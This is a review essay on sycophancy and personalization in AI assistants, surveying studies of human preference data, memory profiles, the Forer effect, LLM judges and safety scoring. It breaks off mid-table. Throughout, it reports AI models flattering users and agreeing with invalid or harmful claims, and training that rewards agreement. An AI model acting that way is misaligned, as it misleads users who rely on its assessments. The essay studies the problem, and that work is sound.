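Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested whether three datasets of human judgments show a preference for agreement. They define sycophancy as inappropriate agreement, because an assistant is right to agree with a correct claim. An LLM grader therefore first assessed whether each user's claim was valid, then scored the response from 0 (strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation). The grader matched the majority of three human labels on 92% of 299 test examples.

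The researchers counted how often the response that people preferred was the more agreeable one of the pair.

| Dataset | Who made the choice | Preferred response more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers choosing as if they had written the requests | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | Users voting on an open website | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
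| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

In all three datasets, the two responses were most often equally agreeable. When they differed, people chose the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in Arena and HH-RLHF, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that this weakens the simple explanation that models learn to flatter because people generally prefer agreement.

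Much of the preference was also for justified agreement. The researchers took the share of comparisons in which the preferred response was more agreeable, subtracted the share in which it was less agreeable, and broke down the difference by type of claim.

| Type of claim by the user | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1% | +11.5% | +3.1% |
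| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7% | +19.6% | +3.3% |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

In HH-RLHF and Community Alignment, the preference for agreement was weaker, or even reversed, when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims rather than valid ones. In Arena, it was stronger for the invalid claims. Arena comes closest to first-person judgment because visitors vote on answers to their own prompts. Some of these claims presumably concern the voter's own behaviour, as in Cheng and colleagues' experiments. The margin in favour of agreement in Arena also rose from 7.8% for low-stakes claims to 16.3% for high-stakes ones, while in HH-RLHF it fell from 12.5% to 2.9%.

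The 23.4% figure is less precise than it looks. The researchers report categories with more than 100 comparisons. If this one had only slightly more than 100, and half were ties, the sampling error would be about 13 points either way. The preference would still be positive, but it might not be larger than the one for valid factual claims. Arena's pairs also usually come from two different models, so the more agreeable answer may have been better in other respects. The contrast between datasets is suggestive, but it can't show that votes differ because the voters were judging answers to their own questions, since the three groups of people, their prompts and their instructions also differed.

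A modest average preference can still affect training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that when a dataset contains many valid claims, people may have good reasons to reward agreement, but a model trained on their ratings may still learn to associate agreement with reward. Suppose hundreds of founders correctly prefer answers that endorse their sound plans. A model trained on those votes might learn to endorse plans in general, including the one backed by six months of savings. The researchers did not train a model on the human votes, so their analysis doesn't measure how often this happens.

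The researchers trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on the judgments of an LLM judge. They chose 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that were likely to make the judge favour sycophantic answers. Another LLM wrote instructions for scoring responses by each value, and some of these rewarded answers for validating the user's views. After 1,000 training steps, models trained with a judge that emphasized the value inappropriately agreed with 39.9% of test messages, compared with 36.9% for models trained with a judge that emphasized its opposite. The effect was small, but it shows that replacing users with an outside judge doesn't remove the reward for agreement if the judge's instructions equate being supportive with agreeing.

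Bhattacharjee and colleagues also measured how personalization changes the answers themselves. They gave 14 models 3,298 messages that they had designed to elicit agreement with an invented user. Adding a one-paragraph profile of that user just before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different user made little difference, so the added text alone does not explain the effect.

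Earlier conversations had a smaller effect. Without a profile, a long conversation containing personal material raised inappropriate agreement by 1.7 to 2.55 points, even when the conversation came from a different invented user. A long conversation about science and mathematics lowered it by 1.45 points. Placing such a technical conversation between the profile and the message reduced the profile's effect from 6.97 to 3.87 points. These results show that adding a relevant profile can change how much an answer agrees with the user as well as how closely it matches their circumstances. Because the users and messages were artificial, these figures can't be used to estimate how often ChatGPT or any other product agrees too readily with its users.

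### What if the user wants reassurance?

A user could object that nothing is wrong with preferring agreement. People have considerable authority over what is good for them. If someone asks an assistant for comfort and feels comforted, a high rating seems accurate. An outsider who insists that the user needed criticism may just be imposing different values.

Accounts from ChatGPT users give this objection some support. For *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025 in the Reddit community r/ChatGPT. Many users reported that answers that validated them had helped them recognize abuse, get through a mental health crisis or criticize themselves less. Some said these answers had saved their lives.

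One commenter who worked in mental health argued that the model went beyond calling people wonderful by acknowledging how far they had come and how much courage it took to ask for help. Another user defended a woman who had found ChatGPT helpful during her divorce, though its critics said it only flattered her. The user argued that outsiders did not know what she was going through and that validation seemed to be exactly what she needed.

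Noshin and colleagues estimate that about 10% of the discussions expressed positive feelings about sycophancy or related behaviour and about 9% expressed serious concerns. They made these estimates by counting words in posts they found with search terms such as "flattery", so the figures don't show how common either view is among ChatGPT users. The accounts are also self-reports, and nobody checked how the users were doing later.

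How far the objection applies depends partly on whether a rating reflects the user's tastes or needs. Users are the best judges of how warmly they want an assistant to speak, and of whether they want to hear criticism tonight or next week. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised a choice of default personalities, which would let users act on such tastes. Reassurance can also meet a need, since a frightened person may have to calm down before they can think about what to do.

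Reassurance can also be true. Someone who has left an abusive partner may have been right to leave, and may need to hear that. Bhattacharjee and colleagues treat agreement as appropriate when the claim is valid or the user's experience deserves acknowledgement. An evaluation that penalized every validating answer would therefore penalize some that fit the user well.

The objection is much weaker when the reassurance comforts users only because they mistake it for an honest assessment. The would-be founder is relieved to hear that the plan is sound because that seems to mean the money will last, but wanting the money to last doesn't qualify them to judge whether it will.

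Some of the Reddit accounts describe users discovering such a mistake. One person had been convinced that a project would succeed because ChatGPT praised it, but lost all motivation and no longer knew what to believe after realizing that the praise was simply meant to please. Another deliberately proposed bad ideas for a startup and found that ChatGPT supported those too. The discovery would have mattered little to these users if they had wanted only encouragement, but they had relied on the praise as information.

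Noshin and colleagues also describe a user with health anxiety who asked ChatGPT for statistics about illnesses. ChatGPT supplied them without question and offered to continue, which kept the user's anxiety going. The user later described the request itself as part of the problem. ChatGPT may have met the user's immediate wish at the expense of their need.

A user's own wishes can conflict in a similar way. Some people on r/ChatGPT had written standing instructions asking the assistant to challenge their reasoning, and the researchers estimate that about 8% of the discussions were about prompts or instructions for reducing sycophancy. Someone who writes such instructions may still dislike the resulting criticism and rate it low.

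The instruction and the rating both come from the user, so deferring to the user doesn't settle which one should count. On questions about what the user needs, the instruction should count for more, because the user wrote it before knowing which of their ideas the assistant would criticize. Evidence about whether users later regret acting on answers they approved of would help test this.

Personal conflicts raise a further difficulty because they affect people other than the user. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies made participants less willing to repair a relationship, which probably harms the other person. A user's authority over their own good doesn't extend to deciding what they owe a friend. The finding doesn't by itself show that the replies served participants badly, since someone who wants to end a friendship may be content to leave it unrepaired. But the replies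 fit poorly if the participant valued the relationship or would have wanted to know that they were in the wrong.

The objection is strongest when someone knowingly asks for reassurance. Suppose the founder has already resigned, understands the risk and wants encouragement before the first day. An assistant can offer it without claiming that six months of savings will last a year. The founder's rating is then good evidence that the encouragement was welcome, but poor evidence of how long the savings will last.

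## Does personalization itself make users' ratings less reliable?

Personalization could distort users' ratings in two ways beyond ordinary flattery. An assistant that knows users' opinions and self-image can agree with more of what they think, so its answers may please them more without fitting any better. Users who believe an answer was written for them may also rate it highly for that reason alone. Strictly speaking, both problems concern validity rather than reliability, because a user could give the same inflated rating every time.

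### Does knowing the user make an assistant more agreeable?

*PersistBench* (2026), a benchmark for assistants with long-term memory, defines memory-induced sycophancy as deferring to stored beliefs or traits of the user when a question calls for a neutral, factual answer. For example, if the would-be founder once said that banks are a trap, a sycophantic assistant might play down the advantages of a loan when asked how business loans work.

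Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested this with real chat histories. For two weeks, 38 students at American colleges sent a study chatbot the text questions they would normally ask an AI, an average of about 90 each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts. They adapted the conflicts from r/AmITheAsshole posts in which readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, rewriting them so that any student could plausibly have asked. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't hint that the user had done something wrong. GPT-4o labeled the answers, and its labels matched the majority of three human annotators 81.5% of the time.

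Each model answered with no context, with a student's full conversation history, and with a memory profile, a summary of the student extracted from that history. The table shows the estimated change in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with conversation history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
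| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

Memory profiles had a large effect on three models and no significant effect on the other two, so the problem depends on the model. Llama's results are the least certain because the researchers had to exclude the 38% of conversation histories for which it produced nonsense.

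The profiles also came with an instruction to personalize the answer, and Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction mattered more than the facts about the student. The way a system builds its memory may matter too. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) compared three memory systems with ordinary chat history across five models. The memory systems made the models more sycophantic than chat history did, and the step that extracts memories from conversations accounted for a substantial part of the increase. Perhaps this step keeps the user's opinions and drops the routine exchanges around them.

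Having more to agree with is therefore only part of the explanation. Jain and colleagues also gave the models long conversations that had nothing to do with the student, and sycophancy still rose by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout, 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5 for GPT 4.1 Mini. In the two models they checked, how accurately the model could describe the student's personality made no significant difference. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' study, it did matter whether the profile described the right user, perhaps because they aimed each message at a particular user. Jain and colleagues used the same ten conflicts for everyone, so a student's profile would seldom have contained an opinion about those conflicts.

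The students never rated this advice, so the effect on ratings has to be inferred. In Cheng and colleagues' live chats, participants rated response quality 0.46 points higher when the assistant endorsed them than when it disapproved. If a memory profile makes an assistant endorse the user in 45 more conversations out of 100, as with Gemini 2.5 Pro, its average rating would rise by about 0.2 points (0.45 × 0.46) with no improvement in fit. For GPT 4.1 Mini, the rise would be about 0.07 points. These are rough estimates because the two studies had different participants and defined endorsement differently. Still, they suggest that a small gain in ratings after a developer adds memory could come entirely from extra agreement.

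The size of the effect in current assistants is uncertain. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, and Jain and colleagues built the profiles with their own simple method because they couldn't test the memory features of commercial products directly.

### Forer's identical sketches

Psychologists studied the second distortion long before language models. In *The Fallacy of Personal Validation*, Forer (1949) described a demonstration in his introductory psychology class. He gave 39 students a questionnaire about their hobbies, reading, personal characteristics and ambitions, and promised each a short personality sketch based on the answers. A week later, every student received a typed sketch with their name on it.

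The sketches were identical. Forer had taken most of the 13 statements from a newsstand astrology book. They included "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself" and "Security is one of your major goals in life." The students rated how well the sketch revealed the basic characteristics of their personality, from 0 (poor) to 5 (perfect). The average was 4.26, and only five students gave a rating below 4.

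The students also marked each statement as true, false or uncertain. They accepted 10.2 of the 13 on average, so many of them gave high ratings to a sketch they knew was partly wrong. One student accepted only five statements and gave the sketch a 2, but still gave the questionnaire a 4 for how well it revealed personality. Forer concluded that people are more easily misled when they rate a whole sketch than when they judge its statements one by one. A single star rating for an AI answer has the same weakness.

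An assistant could write in this style without using any facts about the user. It could tell the would-be founder, "You think carefully before big decisions, but you also know when to trust yourself." The founder might well agree and conclude that the assistant understood them.

Forer's experiment shows that a high rating is poor evidence of tailoring. It doesn't show that putting the students' names on the sketches raised the ratings, because no comparison group read the same sketch as a description of people in general. The statements were true of most students, who may have given high ratings for that reason.

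### Does the label change the rating?

People tend to accept vague, general statements as descriptions of their own personality. This is called the Barnum effect or the Forer effect, and Dickson and Kelly (1985) reviewed research on it in *The 'Barnum Effect' in Personality Assessment*. In a 1972 experiment by Snyder and Larson, participants who were told that a general sketch had been written specifically for them rated it as a more accurate description of themselves than participants who were told it was generally true of people.

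Several later studies found the same result. Two others found no significant difference, although most of their comparisons differed in the same direction. Dickson and Kelly conclude that labelling a sketch "for you" can increase acceptance of it. They also found that people accept favourable sketches more readily than unfavourable ones, so flattery and the label could both raise the rating of the same text.

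Ratings also depend on how the question is worded. In 1977, Greene found that students called a general sketch accurate when asked about its accuracy. When asked whether it described them as a unique person, they said it didn't and recognised that it could apply equally well to their classmates. In a 1984 study by Harris and Greene, students rated a general sketch as more accurate but less individual than real feedback from a personality test. Accuracy ratings alone would have ranked the general text above the tailored one. Asking whether an AI answer would also suit most other people might catch some of these cases.

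There is little evidence that labeling an AI answer as personalized raises its rating. *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* (2026) notes that researchers have observed placebo effects with AI systems, in which people's expectations change their experience of a system even when the system is the same. In one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people also rated a reply lower when they believed an AI had written it. So beliefs about where an answer came from can change its rating, but believing that an AI wrote an answer is different from believing that it was written for you.

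### Can users recognise real tailoring?

A label could do little harm if users can tell from the text alone whether an answer suits them. Jain and colleagues tested this with political questions. They asked two models to explain one policy that the US government could adopt on each of ten topics, such as immigration or healthcare. For each topic, a student saw one answer written with their conversation history and one without it, in random order, and rated how closely each reflected their political views on a four-point scale.

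On average, access to the history made no significant difference to the scores. But students had also rated how accurately each model could describe their politics, and answers written with the history scored higher when students rated that accuracy highly. A model rated as very accurate scored about a quarter to half a point higher than one that had inferred nothing about the student. This suggests that students noticed tailoring when it was based on correct information. However, the regression doesn't adjust for how generously each student rates, so students who gave high marks to everything could have produced part of the pattern. An answer can also match a person's politics without serving them well, and Jain and colleagues treat excessive matching as another form of sycophancy.

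Experiments on advertising and persuasion give mixed results on the effects of personalization. In *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025), a language model wrote advertisements aimed at people with particular personality traits. For openness to experience, people whose personality matched the ad rated the product higher than people whose personality didn't (4.14 against 3.71). For neuroticism, the matched group's rating was slightly lower (3.84 against 4.00), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes one study in which broad arguments worked as well as personalized ones. In another, simulated users predicted that a personalized chatbot would lead to more environmentally friendly behaviour, but real participants' behaviour didn't change significantly.

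People may find concrete errors easier to recognise. Dickson and Kelly describe experiments in which Greene and colleagues gave students their real personality profile and one with the scores reversed. Senior and graduate students could reliably pick out their own. Second-year students could do so only in the larger of two experiments, and they were better at recognising their intellectual strengths and weaknesses than their personal traits. If this carries over to AI answers, the label should matter most when the advice is vague. The founder would probably notice an answer that assumed two years of savings, but not one that assumed the wrong attitude to risk.

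### The label-swap test

These experiments vary either the tailoring or the label. Varying both at once would show how much each contributes to a user's rating. In a label-swap test, researchers would randomly give each user an answer tailored either to them or to someone else who asked a similar question. They would also randomly tell the user either that the answer was written for them or that it was written for a general audience.

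The numbers below are invented. They show the average ratings, on a five-point scale, that three kinds of user would give.

| Answer and label | Users who detect fit | Users who respond to the label | Users who do both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored to the user, "written for you" | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Tailored to the user, "written for everyone" | 3.8 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| Tailored to someone else, "written for you" | 3.0 | 3.8 | 3.4 |
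| Tailored to someone else, "written for everyone" | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

If users detect fit, their ratings change with the text and stay the same when only the label changes. If they respond to the label, they rate an answer written for a stranger as highly as their own whenever they believe it was written for them. This difference would not show up in many evaluations, because users know which answer is personalized and which is generic. They are in effect comparing the top row with the bottom row, and the personalized answer wins by 0.8 points in all three columns.

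An answer personalized for a stranger is a better comparison than a generic one because it is about as specific as the user's own. But it can't contain details that are obviously wrong for the user, such as a reference to children they don't have, so researchers would need to choose answers that adapt to a person's situation without naming personal facts. This would also protect the stranger's privacy. Researchers should use only low-stakes questions, since some participants will receive advice meant for someone else, and they should explain the deception afterwards, as Forer did.

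Even if users clearly prefer the answer personalized for them, it may not fit them better. An assistant that knows the user may also agree with them more, and the user may be rewarding the agreement. Researchers could reduce this problem by comparing answers that agree with the user to the same extent. They would also have to decide whether testing one answer is enough, since a label saying that an answer is personalized might impress users at first but have little effect after many answers. *Personality as Relational Infrastructure* (2026), in which 90 participants rated AI-written messages encouraging physical activity, distinguishes the effect of tailoring a single message from the effect of receiving tailored messages repeatedly.

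### When personal details put users off

Users can also react badly to personalization. Jain and colleagues cite an earlier study by Jones and colleagues, who trained models on people's own social media posts. Many participants described the resulting chatbots as creepy, invasive or uncanny.

Hu, Long and colleagues (2026), in *OP-Bench*, built a benchmark for what they call over-personalization, with 1,700 test items based on the profiles of 20 users. It has three categories:

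- Irrelevance means bringing up personal facts that the question doesn't call for. In one item, a software engineer asks for fun things to do with a six-year-old nephew, and an assistant might be tempted to suggest coding.
- Sycophancy means giving in to the user's beliefs, values or false memories. One user asks whether the assistant remembers hearing about their studies in Germany, which they never mentioned.
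- Repetition means giving nearly the same answer to different questions by returning to the same facts about the user.

Hu and colleagues tested six models, each without memory and with four different memory systems. Lower scores mean more over-personalization, and the models scored 26.2% to 61.1% lower with memory than without it. Without memory, GPT-4o-mini almost never brought up personal facts in reply to unrelated questions and scored 99.9 out of 100 on those items. With the memory system MemU, it scored 38.0. The researchers found that the memory systems retrieved stored facts even when none were relevant, and that the models then gave those facts more than twice as much weight as the question.

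These figures don't show how often over-personalization happens in ordinary use, because the benchmark includes only questions on which memory had already caused a problem. To choose them, 12 annotators read a user's profile, imagined being that user and compared an answer written with memory to one written without it. Hu and colleagues kept a question only if the annotators judged the answer with memory inappropriate by comparison, which left 1,700 of 4,289 candidates. They did not ask any of the 20 users, so the selection shows what the annotators expected users to dislike.

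Users may dislike a personal detail whether or not it improves the answer. If the founder asks for a cake recipe and the assistant mentions their savings, a low rating is fair, because the remark is useless and perhaps unsettling. But if the assistant mentions the savings in its advice about quitting, the founder may be just as irritated, and a low rating would penalize the most useful sentence in the answer. Removing personal details indiscriminately isn't a good solution. Hu and colleagues tested methods of filtering or condensing memories before the model answered. The methods that most reduced over-personalization often made the assistant worse at recalling facts it needed.

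Users' dislike of seeing personal details in an answer can also hide the effect of a "written for you" label, because the dislike lowers ratings while the label raises them. Users can tell that an answer is personalized if it opens with "Since you have six months of savings", whatever label the researchers attach. A label-swap test could include two versions of the same tailored advice, one that mentions the savings and one that only recommends a budget for six months. If users rate the first version lower, they are reacting to the mention of their savings, because the advice is the same.

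## Can an annotator who is told about the user judge on the user's behalf?

Users who rate advice about their own plans may favor answers that agree with them, while outsiders often lack the facts needed to tell which answer fits the user better. An informed annotator, a third party who sees the user's profile, history or criteria before judging, could in principle avoid both problems. In the business example, this annotator would know about the six months of savings and would have no personal reason to prefer an answer that calls the plan brave.

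### What the annotator sees and is asked

The simplest option is to show annotators a short persona, but judges given ten facts about a stranger did only moderately better than chance. Hu and colleagues gave their annotators more information, on a screen with three panels. One showed the user's profile and stored memories, another showed the request and two unlabelled responses, and the third had buttons for marking the more over-personalized response. The screen also highlighted relevant memories, and annotators needed about a minute per request. Highlighting saves time, but someone has to decide beforehand which memories matter, and that decision is a large part of the judgment.

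The annotators in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* judged one attribute at a time, which makes the task easier. But the would-be founder has the savings, the ambition and the dislike of criticism all at once, and an answer that suits one of these may not suit another. Other designs give the annotator the user's past ratings or criteria the user wrote.

The annotator can be a crowd worker, a professional or a language model. Crowd workers cost little, but a professional such as a financial adviser has a better idea of how long a new business takes to bring in money. A language model can read years of conversations that no hired annotator would have time for. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) surveyed 31 personalization papers from ACL 2025, a leading conference on language technology. Seventeen used language models as judges, and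 only two studied real end users.

The annotator also needs to be told whether to predict what the user would like or assess what is good for the user. An annotator who knows how attached the founder is to the plan could predict that the founder will like the answer that praises it and still judge the candid answer better for them.

Researchers can check an annotator's prediction of how much a user will like a response by asking the user. But if the user rates responses higher when they contain praise, an annotator who predicts those ratings perfectly will reproduce that preference. An annotator who judges whether the response benefits the user could disregard the preference for praise, but researchers couldn't use the user's rating to confirm that judgment and would need another check.

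Some studies mix the two questions. *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* asked annotators which system would satisfy the user more, which covered both helpfulness and tone. Pairs of annotators gave the same answer 47.4% of the time, or 65.1% with ties excluded. The vague question may not be the only reason they disagreed, but an annotator who thought about what the user would enjoy could easily have chosen differently from one who thought about what would help the user.

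### Would the user like it?

Balepur and colleagues compared predictions of what users would like with the reactions of real users. They built MyScholarQA, an assistant that writes reports from scientific papers. The user picks some papers, and an LLM uses them to infer a profile of what the user knows, believes and writes. When the user asks a question, the system proposes actions, such as adding a section on metrics, and then writes a report that carries out those the user approves.

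MyScholarQA did well in automated tests with synthetic users. The researchers then interviewed 21 computer science researchers who already used similar tools. Each brought five papers and three questions, and had 90 minutes to correct the profile, choose actions and rate the reports while thinking aloud. Together they made 1,044 judgments and were satisfied with 73% of what they saw. One of the researchers sorted the complaints about the rest, and found nine common faults:

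- Profiles used terms that didn't match the user's field, applied a claim about some of the user's papers to all of them, presented general conventions of the field as personal habits, or drew contrasts that misdescribed the user.
- Proposed actions were too narrow or strayed from the question.
- Reports lacked detail, had a format the user didn't want, or ignored part of an action.

The automated tests had covered more than ten aspects of quality, including the accuracy of citations, but had not detected any of these faults.

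Balepur and colleagues tested whether LLM judges could have predicted the complaints. For each fault, they matched every output that a user had disliked for that reason with two that the same user had liked, one chosen at random and one similar in style to the disliked output. Four LLMs then predicted whether the user would like each output. The LLMs had the same papers, actions and highlights as the user, a definition of the fault and six worked examples.

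There were two liked outputs for every disliked one, so a judge that always answered "like" would be right about two-thirds of the time. None of the LLMs did significantly better than that on any fault. Giving them three worked examples instead of none made little difference, and removing the definitions didn't help either.

This is a demanding test, because the researchers chose some of the liked outputs because they resembled disliked ones. Only about 280 of the 1,044 judgments were negative, spread over more than nine kinds of complaint, so the test could also have missed a modest ability to predict them. Balepur and colleagues acknowledge that other prompts, or a model trained on more user feedback, might do better. But a developer who simply gives a general-purpose LLM the user's papers and asks what the user would like has no good reason to trust the answer.

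In their results, an LLM judge given a synthetic user's profile chose the personalized actions over generic ones in 91% to 95% of comparisons. In an early trial with five real users, participants liked about 60% of the personalized actions and about 60% of the generic ones. The judge detected that the personalized actions matched the profile, but the match apparently didn't make them more welcome, so its choices could easily have misled the developers. Five people are too few for a firm comparison, however, and all five preferred the personalized reports to generic ones.

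Informed outsiders can also agree with one another because they lack the same information. *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that operate a computer, had two people rate how satisfied a simulated user would be with the results of 22 tasks. They saw the dialogue, the final answer and, where applicable, the user's profile, but not the original task. Their ratings agreed fairly well with those of an external LLM judge (kappa of 0.52 and 0.60) and less well with the simulated user's. But the simulated user had the full description of what it needed, and its ratings better separated successful results from failures. A developer who validated the external judge against these two annotators might therefore have discarded the simulated user's ratings, which were more informative. The simulated user was a language model, so the result doesn't show how well real people recognise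 failures.

### Learning from a person's earlier judgments

A person's past judgments show what they chose when faced with actual answers, which is more specific than a profile's general description. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026), presented at the SIGdial conference on dialogue systems, tested whether an LLM can learn from such judgments to predict one individual's choices.

Thirty-two trained annotators compared pairs of AI responses for helpfulness, harmlessness or both, and could prefer either response or choose "neutral". Afterwards they watched a replay of their session and explained their choices aloud. For each annotator, the researchers set aside 60 judgments for testing and drew between one and eight examples from another 40. Four LLMs then predicted the 60 test judgments. The table shows their average accuracy. Random guessing would give 33.3%.

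| What the LLM knew about the annotator | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| Past choices | 48.9% | 50.1% |
| Past choices and a record of clicks and reading times | 45.7% | 49.2% |
| Past choices and spoken reasons | 50.5% | 53.7% |
| All of these | 46.9% | 51.0% |

The annotators' reasons improved the predictions most. A reason such as "I don't trust an answer that never mentions the risks" can apply to many later cases, but with a single choice, the judge has to guess which feature mattered. Reasons took about five times as long per item to collect as clicks, but the clicks made the predictions worse.

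Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given eight examples with reasons, was 9.9 percentage points more accurate on harmlessness than without examples, and 5.8 points more accurate on helpfulness. This was one of the best of 64 combinations of model, number of examples and type of information, and the average gains across all 64 were 2.8 and 1.4 points. Some of the benefit came from using the same annotator's examples, since accuracy was 2.8 points lower on harmlessness and 4.4 points lower on helpfulness when the examples came from a different annotator.

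The predictions made by He and colleagues were not significantly more accurate than always guessing each annotator's most frequent answer, such as "neutral". That makes their result easier to reconcile with the one from MyScholarQA. Judges given personal examples did better than a judge that knew nothing about the person, but neither study showed a judge that reliably did better than giving the same answer every time.

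He and colleagues also looked at the roughly one-fifth of cases in which an annotator disagreed with the majority. The LLMs predicted the annotator's choice in about 36% of these. The researchers point out that a judge that follows the majority would get none of them right. But random guessing among three options would get 33%, so the LLMs were only slightly better than chance on the cases where individual taste mattered most. They were also less accurate for annotators who often disagreed with others, the people with the most to gain from a personalized judge. On helpfulness, they were much less accurate for annotators who often chose "neutral".

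The study probably doesn't show the limit of the method. All four models date from 2024 or 2025, and the annotators didn't repeat any judgments later, so we don't know how often they would have agreed with themselves. A more basic problem is that the annotators read other people's conversations, and the responses weren't personalized for anyone. The LLMs therefore learned how an annotator rates, which may differ from how the same person would react to advice about their own savings.

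*Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (2026) has the same limitation, but its results are consistent with He and colleagues' comparison between annotators. Experts who used a common rubric still gave business ideas different scores, and LLM judges adapted to one expert matched that expert better than judges adapted to the group. So past judgments can help a model imitate an evaluator. But a model adapted to a founder's judgments might also learn to imitate the founder's liking for praise.

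### Is it good for the user?

Kempermann and colleagues studied judgments of benefit, specifically safety. They prepared questions about health and money that anyone might ask, modelled on Reddit posts, and collected answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice invented clients of low, medium and high vulnerability. The highly vulnerable clients had several problems that made one another worse, such as debt, chronic illness and isolation.

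The judge, OpenAI's o3 model, scored each answer from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), once for a generic user and once for a particular client whose profile it was given. Both scores took into account how likely harm was, how severe it would be and how well the answer guarded against it.

The same answers scored about 5 ("safe") without a profile and about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") with the profile of a highly vulnerable client. For clients of medium vulnerability, the score fell by about a point on health questions and hardly changed on financial ones. For clients of low vulnerability, it stayed the same or rose slightly.

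The assistants had not seen the profiles, so a low score means that advice suitable for most people could harm this particular person, not that the assistant ignored what it knew about the client. An assistant might avoid the problem by first asking about the client's circumstances.

Real users often mention some of their circumstances, so the researchers repeated the test with one, three or five facts about the client added to each question. Professionals ranked the facts by how much they mattered for safe advice, and regular LLM users ranked them by how likely they would be to mention them. The two rankings largely agreed, and the choice between them made no significant difference. For highly vulnerable clients, the score with the full profile rose from 3 to almost 4 but was still about a point lower than the score without the profile. An annotator who sees only the prompt may therefore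 lack important facts even when the user is fairly forthcoming.

Kempermann and colleagues refined o3's instructions by reading its reasoning on trial cases, but they did not validate its scores against experts' judgments. They are somewhat reassured that the same pattern appeared across three assistants and two subjects. However, o3 scored all the answers, so a bias in o3 would also appear across all of them. For example, o3 might give a lower score to any advice for someone with debts and a chronic illness. The second experiment offers some evidence against this, because answers to more detailed questions scored higher even though the clients were the same. But it can't show that 3 was the right score. Clinicians and financial advisers might have given a different one, or disagreed among themselves as the three mental health experts did.

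### Health advice to real users

Kempermann and colleagues used invented clients. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, applied the same scoring method to real conversations. They paid 1,252 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their chat histories, and found 15,555 conversations about health in them.

For 5,657 of these, the user had already revealed something relevant in an earlier conversation. GPT-5-mini compiled a profile of such facts, including chronic conditions, habits, family circumstances and finances. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview then scored ChatGPT's answers with and without the profile. A conversation counted as high-risk if any of its answers scored 3 or less out of 7.

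| Country | Conversations | High-risk without profile | High-risk with profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1,834 | 29.3% | 44.4% |
| Brazil | 2,772 | 26.1% | 42.7% |
| Nigeria | 566 | 38.3% | 51.8% |
| Pakistan | 485 | 36.5% | 51.1% |

The high-risk rate was 1.35 to 1.64 times as high with the profile as without it. In every country, about a quarter of the conversations first rated acceptable were rated high-risk with the profile. Only 5.6% to 9.9% of those first rated high-risk changed to acceptable.

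The high-risk share rose the most in conversations about fitness, by 26 to 30 percentage points. That makes sense, because heavy lifting is fine for most people but dangerous for someone recovering from surgery, and an annotator without the user's profile would see ordinary exercise advice.

The judge was again a model, Gemini. To check its scores, one of the two researchers read 100 conversations from each country, including 128 that Gemini had rated high-risk, and could identify a concrete fault in every one. Common faults were incorrect or harmful advice and failing to refer the user to a professional. But the check covered only scores given without a profile, not the verdicts that changed when a profile was added. The researcher was also looking for faults in conversations already rated high-risk, which makes them easier to find. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella describe the scores as measures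 of risk and did not observe what happened to the users' health.

Part of the drop in scores may also come from scoring the answers twice. The most common score without a profile in the health conversations was 7, the top of the scale. If Gemini's scores vary a little from one attempt to the next, an answer that first received a 7 can only stay there or fall. This probably doesn't explain the whole drop, since between 12% and 15% of conversations lost three points or more. Scoring the same answers with a stranger's profile would help separate the effect of the user's own facts from the effect of adding any list of health problems.

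Both studies show that information about the user changes a model's safety verdict, often by a lot, but not that the new verdict is more accurate. It plausibly is, because a judge can't take an ulcer into account without being told about it. But once told, the judge can also give the ulcer too much weight.

### Knowing how much a fact should matter

Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues (2026) tested this second possibility in *PERSEVALBENCH*, using a benchmark of 403 invented conversation histories. Each history ends in a request and comes with two responses, one that uses the history properly and one that contains a deliberate error. In one history, a user first wants only online options and later asks for a mix of online and in-person. A response that still offers only online options relies on an outdated preference.

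The judge reads the history and a single response, then gives one of three verdicts: the response uses the user's information appropriately, uses too little of it, or uses it where it shouldn't apply or gives it too much weight. The researchers had two graduate students judge 100 of the scenarios the same way. The table compares them with the four models for which the paper reports separate results. Only the last column includes the 24 scenarios whose errors combine both faults.

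| Judge | Recognised too little personalization (36 responses) | Recognised too much personalization (40 responses) | Wrongly faulted a good response (100 responses) |
|---|---|---|---|
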